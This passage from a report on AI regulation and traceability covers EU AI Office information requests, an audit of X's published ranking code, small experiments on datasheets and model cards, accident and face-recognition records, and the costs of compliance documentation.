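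The AI Office sent its first formal requests to two groups of model suppliers on 24 August 2026, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported after an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner.

Some developers of "the most advanced" models had to tell the Commission how they protect their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not written to every supplier because it had already been in close contact with some. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request.

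The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had either not published the summary of their training data or not answered earlier informal questions.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model suppliers in the EU, says supervision before August was very cooperative. He found a document titled "Simple request for information" less simple than its title suggested. He concludes that the AI Office now expects suppliers to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, prepared the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

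Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a supplier can face a fine for ignoring a request for information or giving misleading answers. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before imposing a fine, and fines for breaking the rules themselves can reach 3% of annual turnover. No fine or finding from the August requests appears to have become public by early December 2026. The reported questions concerned security and copyright, not whether downstream providers get the information they need, so the requests may do little to help the CV vendor in the short term.

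### How ready the national authorities are

National authorities lag behind the AI Office. Member states were due to report their enforcement arrangements by August 2025, but in July 2026 the European Union act still cited the late establishment of these authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The act does not state how many countries were late or how many specialists the existing authorities employ. A country can also formally appoint an authority long before it has anyone who can examine a language model.

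The Act requires member states to give the authorities enough money, equipment and staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data protection and fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of staff. The amendments also provide for "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but leave the amount to be set in the EU's budget. A small country can ask the scientific panel for help, although it may have to pay for the experts' time.

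Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to those products. The amendments let them submit a single application under the AI Act and the existing product law. If approvals take longer than six months, manufacturers could have trouble finding an assessor in time. But if authorities approve bodies hastily, they would weaken the main outside check on AI in medicine.

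### Outside auditors in the United States

In the US, the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from large AI companies. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first contracts may define the auditors' task before those standards are set.

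An auditor hired this way is like one the CV vendor might hire for its self-assessment. In both cases, the company pays the auditor and, unless the coming standards require otherwise, can decide what the auditor may examine and publish. In the EU's model evaluations, by contrast, the Commission selects the experts and can fine a supplier that refuses them access.

Voluntary audits are faster, and a company may show more to an auditor it trusts than to a regulator that can fine it. Whether they reveal faults will depend largely on whether the auditors can query the models, inspect their internals and talk to staff, and whether the company can end the contract if it dislikes the findings.

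## Does traceability help people find and correct faults, and what does it cost?

*From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) describes the expectation behind most transparency rules. When an automated system causes harm, people should be able to find out what went wrong and who is accountable, which should help them prevent it from happening again. The replay that traced the applicant's 62 to a faulty parser met this expectation, but that example is invented, and its vendor had kept every file and version. The limited evidence from real systems suggests that records help people decide where to look, but that missing settings, models or data often prevent them from confirming a cause.

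### Following X's recommendations back to their source

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' timelines, first in 2023 and again in a large update in September 2025. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised in 2023 that anyone would be able to work out with reasonable accuracy what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far an outside auditor can get with the 2025 release. It contains about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from beginning to end, so they started at the timeline and worked backwards:

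1. They listed the components that X described as live or recently changed.
2. They found the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each of these components.
3. They checked that the current timeline could still reach the component, and set aside code that nothing calls.
4. They traced each piece of information upstream until they found its source or the trail left the release.
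5. They put each component into one of four classes and recorded every dead end, meaning a point where running code depends on something that X did not publish.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that converts an account's reputation into a score from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, which is 0.75 unless X overrides it |
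| III: interface only | The request to an outside service and the kind of answer that comes back | The component that attaches labels from X's language model, Grok, to each post |
| IV: opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get additional routes into timelines |

A single post can pass through several classes. Suppose a paying user with a blue checkmark writes a reply, and the software considers showing it to someone who does not follow her. A fixed rule drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old (class I). An outside database supplies her checkmark status, and an outside model predicts 15 kinds of reaction, such as a like or a repost (class III). The code adds up these predictions using weights that X sets elsewhere (class II), since every weight in the release defaults to zero. Two factors of 0.75, one for replies and one for accounts the viewer does not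 follow, then reduce the score to 56% of what it was, unless X has changed them. An auditor can therefore describe the whole calculation but cannot work out the actual score of any post.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends:

| Missing from the release | Dead ends | What an auditor cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranking models | 2 | How they score posts, and how much a checkmark counts |
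| The services and settings behind the scores for shared interests and reputation | 2 | How these scores affect ranking |
| Grok's instructions, the definitions of its labels, and the codes for its topics | 3 | How a post earns a label such as "spam" |
| The source of the evergreen table, the index of evergreen videos, the source of the other verification marks, and a video product | 4 | Who selects posts and accounts for special treatment, and by what criteria |
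| The real values of 30 ranking weights, and the switches for several components | 2 | Which reactions X rewards, and which components run at all |

Because of these gaps, an auditor cannot determine how much verification affects reach, how Grok's judgements affect moderation, or what behaviour the system encourages. The effect of verification was clear in the 2023 code, which multiplied a paying author's score by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else. X has since removed these multipliers, but the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model and could raise or lower a score by an unknown amount.

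Grok made X's system harder to audit. In 2023, X used classifiers for abusive content whose design was visible but whose learned parameters were not. The 2025 code can attach 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post, including whether it is spam, "slop" or politically left, right or neutral. The release does not define these terms. According to a comment in the code, the political label is used only to collect statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no ranking code that uses it. However, the system can log how many left, right and neutral posts it showed each viewer, and they could not tell whether an unpublished program uses those counts. Publishing Grok's instructions would help, but a second run might label the same post differently, so an auditor would also need the labels X stored.

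Leftover code can also mislead an auditor. X rebuilt the timeline in 2025 without deleting three older processing routes, and the files for these routes refer to 36 settings that no longer exist in the release. An auditor who skipped the third step would have counted 36 false dead ends in addition to the 13 real ones. She might also have reported that X still exempts verified authors from a filter that it no longer runs. A CV vendor creates the same risk if it hands over both its old and new parsers without marking which one is in use.

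The audit did not confirm any fault in the live service. Bekavac and Mayer could not see which components X had switched on, and they did not examine a rewritten version that X published in January 2026. But they turned vague suspicions into precise requests, such as a request for the ranking scores of otherwise identical posts with and without a checkmark. Approved researchers can make such requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Bekavac and Mayer also ask companies to publish the values in use, list which code is live, and update each release when the product changes. Listing the live code would reveal few secrets and would save every later auditor the work of step three.

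### Do engineers with better documentation notice more problems?

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) describes an early experiment on datasheets. Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud for about 25 minutes while planning a system to recognise thieves in jewellery shops. They received 171 photographs of faces, in which she had deliberately overrepresented men (71%) and white people (89%). Eleven randomly chosen engineers also received a datasheet stating that the source of the pictures was heavily male and white.

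Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet (64%) raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one (33%). The groups were small, so even if datasheets had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. A study would need about 40 engineers in each group to confirm a true difference of this size.

Details of the sessions make it more plausible that the datasheets had an effect. Of the 11 engineers given a datasheet, ten opened it, although three exclaimed at its length. Four first mentioned a problem while reading it, and the one who did not read it never mentioned a problem. All four engineers who considered replacing the flawed dataset had a datasheet.

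But all 12 engineers without a datasheet named at least one problem when Boyd interviewed them, though five did so only after she asked directly about ethical or legal issues. They evidently knew about such problems but had not treated them as part of the task. A manager who asks about these issues at the right moment might therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does, with less effort. Neither the question nor the datasheet would guarantee a good solution. Two engineers considered darkening photographs of white people to balance the data, and one of them dropped the idea because facial features differ too.

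*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports a similar experiment on model cards. Sixteen people who had built and shared models completed a poor model card, half of them with a tool called DocML. The tool displays the sections a card should have, explains each one, and links the text to the code it describes. Three of the eight people with DocML added information about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the other eight did. Even if the tool had no effect, there would be a 10% chance that all three were in the DocML group.

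The researchers had also planted three contradictions between the card and the code, without telling the participants. The eight people with DocML fixed nine of a possible 24, and the eight without it fixed ten. The links made the relevant code easier to find, while several people without them repeatedly scrolled through the whole file. In this small test, easier searching did not lead people to correct more errors. This is worrying for traceability because the tool worked as intended and people still missed most of the contradictions.

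*RiskRAG* (2025), a newer study, measured opinions rather than errors. It asked 50 developers to write to a manager about using a language model in hiring, such as for filtering job applicants. Each developer worked with both the risk sections of an ordinary model card and a structured report that linked risks to uses and countermeasures. They rated the structured report about one point higher on a five-point scale for qualities such as coverage and clarity. These ratings do not show that the developers would have chosen a safer model, because a well-organised report can earn high ratings even if it leaves out an important fault.

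None of these three experiments tracked a product once it was in use, so they do not show whether documentation leads to fewer wrong decisions or shorter investigations.

### Automatic checks on the data

Software can check for some faults while a company prepares its data. In 2021, Stefan Grafberger, Julia Stoyanovich and Sebastian Schelter presented mlinspect, a tool that tracks each step of a data-preparation program and can warn the developer when a step changes a group's share of the data too much.

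Such a check would have caught the CV vendor's employment-gap filter only if the warning threshold was low enough. The filter lowered women's share of the CVs by only about 3% in relative terms, so a 2% threshold would have triggered a warning but a 10% threshold would not. A 2% threshold would probably also have flagged many harmless steps. Comparing removal rates gives a clearer signal, since the filter was almost twice as likely to drop a woman's CV as a man's. Somebody would still have to decide whether the filter was justified. This arithmetic shows what a check could detect, not how many errors such checks have caught in real companies.

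Checks also need to be done at the right level of detail. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) praises the documentation of XTREMESPEECH, a collection of extreme speech from four countries, as otherwise exemplary. Yet the researchers found that the labels for Kenya were unreliable, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The documentation described the collection as a whole, so only someone who tested each country separately could discover the problem. The CV vendor's file could mislead in the same way if it gave only the average rate of disagreement among recruiters, when those at one employer disagreed about almost every candidate.

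### When records settled the cause, and when they were missing

A detailed log helped investigators find software faults after a fatal crash in 2018. In Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's records showed that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path properly. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

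The log alone would have given an incomplete account of the crash. Video from inside the car and records from a streaming service showed that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber changed the software and, because the sensor data had survived, could replay it through the new version, which recognised the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

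South Wales Police lacked the records for a comparable test of its face recognition software, which compared passers-by with a watchlist, because the system deleted the images of everyone it did not match. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, point out that this protected privacy but made it harder to assess fairness. Suppose the software wrongly flags ten women and ten men. If 2,000 women and 8,000 men walked past the camera, the error rate is four times as high for women (0.5%) as for men (0.125%). An assessor without those totals would see only that the number of errors was the same for both groups.

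The software's maker also kept its training data confidential. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that the force had not done enough to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. In a supervised trial, the force could have counted the people in each group and then deleted the pictures, which would have been a better remedy than keeping every face image.

The two cases show that records can be decisive, but we cannot infer from them how often that happens, because an investigation that fails for lack of evidence attracts less attention than a fatal crash.

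### Money, staff time and storage

The most widely cited cost figures for the AI Act are forecasts. In its impact assessment for the 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verifying it another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimates predate the Act's final text, and because they cover all the requirements, they do not isolate the cost of documentation.

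Staff time could raise the cost further. If the CV vendor's employees needed half an hour for each of the 488 questions in the recruitment toolkit by Punzi and colleagues, answering them all once would take 244 hours, or about six working weeks. At an assumed €40 an hour, that would cost €9,760, which alone is more than the Commission's estimate for complying with all the requirements. Later versions should take less time because many answers stay the same, but every change to the language model would mean answering some questions again.

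Costs that do not depend on the number of products are hardest on small firms. A study for the Commission estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A supplier with 20 high-risk products could spread the annual cost across them at €3,570 each, whereas a vendor with one product would have to recover all of it from that product's customers. The simplified documentation form for smaller companies will shorten the paperwork, but they will still have to answer the questions about the language model.

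Storage is cheap for a product like the CV software. If the PDF, prompts and answers for one applicant take up 500 kilobytes, a million applications need 500 gigabytes, which costs $10 a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Systems that record continuously can need much more storage. Chappidi and colleagues mention mobile apps that generate gigabytes of audit data within minutes. For the CV vendor, the bigger technical expense is likely to be keeping old parsers and models working so that an engineer can replay a score.

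### Records kept for show

Record-keeping also changes how people work. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. Some respondents said colleagues had become more careful and thorough.

Twenty-three respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or avoid record-keeping. One had seen people make "mass changes" to information so that it met performance targets, then reverse them after the audit. A hash chain that an outsider can check would expose both the changes and their reversal.

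Employees may have understandable reasons to resist, since 47% of respondents said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. A recruiter who expects her manager to count her overrides may stop overriding the software, and the log will then show fewer disagreements even though the scores have not improved. Separating fault investigations from performance reviews would reduce this incentive. The survey relied on volunteers from an online platform, most with five years of experience or less, so its percentages may not hold for companies in general.

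People can also fill in a form without thinking by copying another one. *RiskRAG* found 64,116 model cards on Hugging Face with a section on risks or limitations, and 96% of these sections were exact duplicates of another card's. Some copying is reasonable, because a compressed model shares many weaknesses with the original. But a section copied from the original model's card omits any weaknesses that compression introduced.

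Even honest authors tend to document what is easiest to describe. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined 100 popular datasets and found that the documentation most often covered how to use the data, while the process that generated the data was very poorly documented. An investigator usually needs to know how the data was generated.

### Do automation and templates lower the cost?

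Software such as AIBoMGen can record hashes, settings and versions with almost no delay. Written documentation, such as model cards, is harder to automate. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 models from the models' papers and other files. Of these cards, 54% were entirely correct. The rest typically had one inaccurate section, often because the cited source did not support the text or because the language model had speculated.

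Generating model cards automatically could save a developer hours of writing, provided that somebody checks the result. It will probably save the least time where documentation is worst. Toma and colleagues chose popular models that already had long cards, and found that the quality of a generated card depended heavily on whether the model had an accompanying paper. Configuration files contributed very little. A small vendor that never recorded how it built its product would give the software almost nothing to work with.

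Some evidence supports shared templates, which make products easier to compare. The developers in the *RiskRAG* study preferred the structured reports. Toma and colleagues also tested a tool that rearranges existing cards into a standard format. In the typical card it lost 4.5% of the pieces of information, and it misplaced content in 1.9% of sections. Neither study measured how many staff hours a company saves or whether readers find more faults.

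Automation can also make empty documentation easier to produce. RiskRAG drafts its reports by collecting risks from the cards of similar models and from a database of AI incidents, and adapting them with a language model. In a test with ten similar models per report, it recovered about 75% of the risks in existing cards, but only 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. The researchers checked ten popular models by hand and judged most of the suggestions relevant, so many of the existing cards were probably incomplete. Such a list can remind a developer of risks to test for, but it cannot reveal a decision such as the employment-gap filter unless somebody recorded it.
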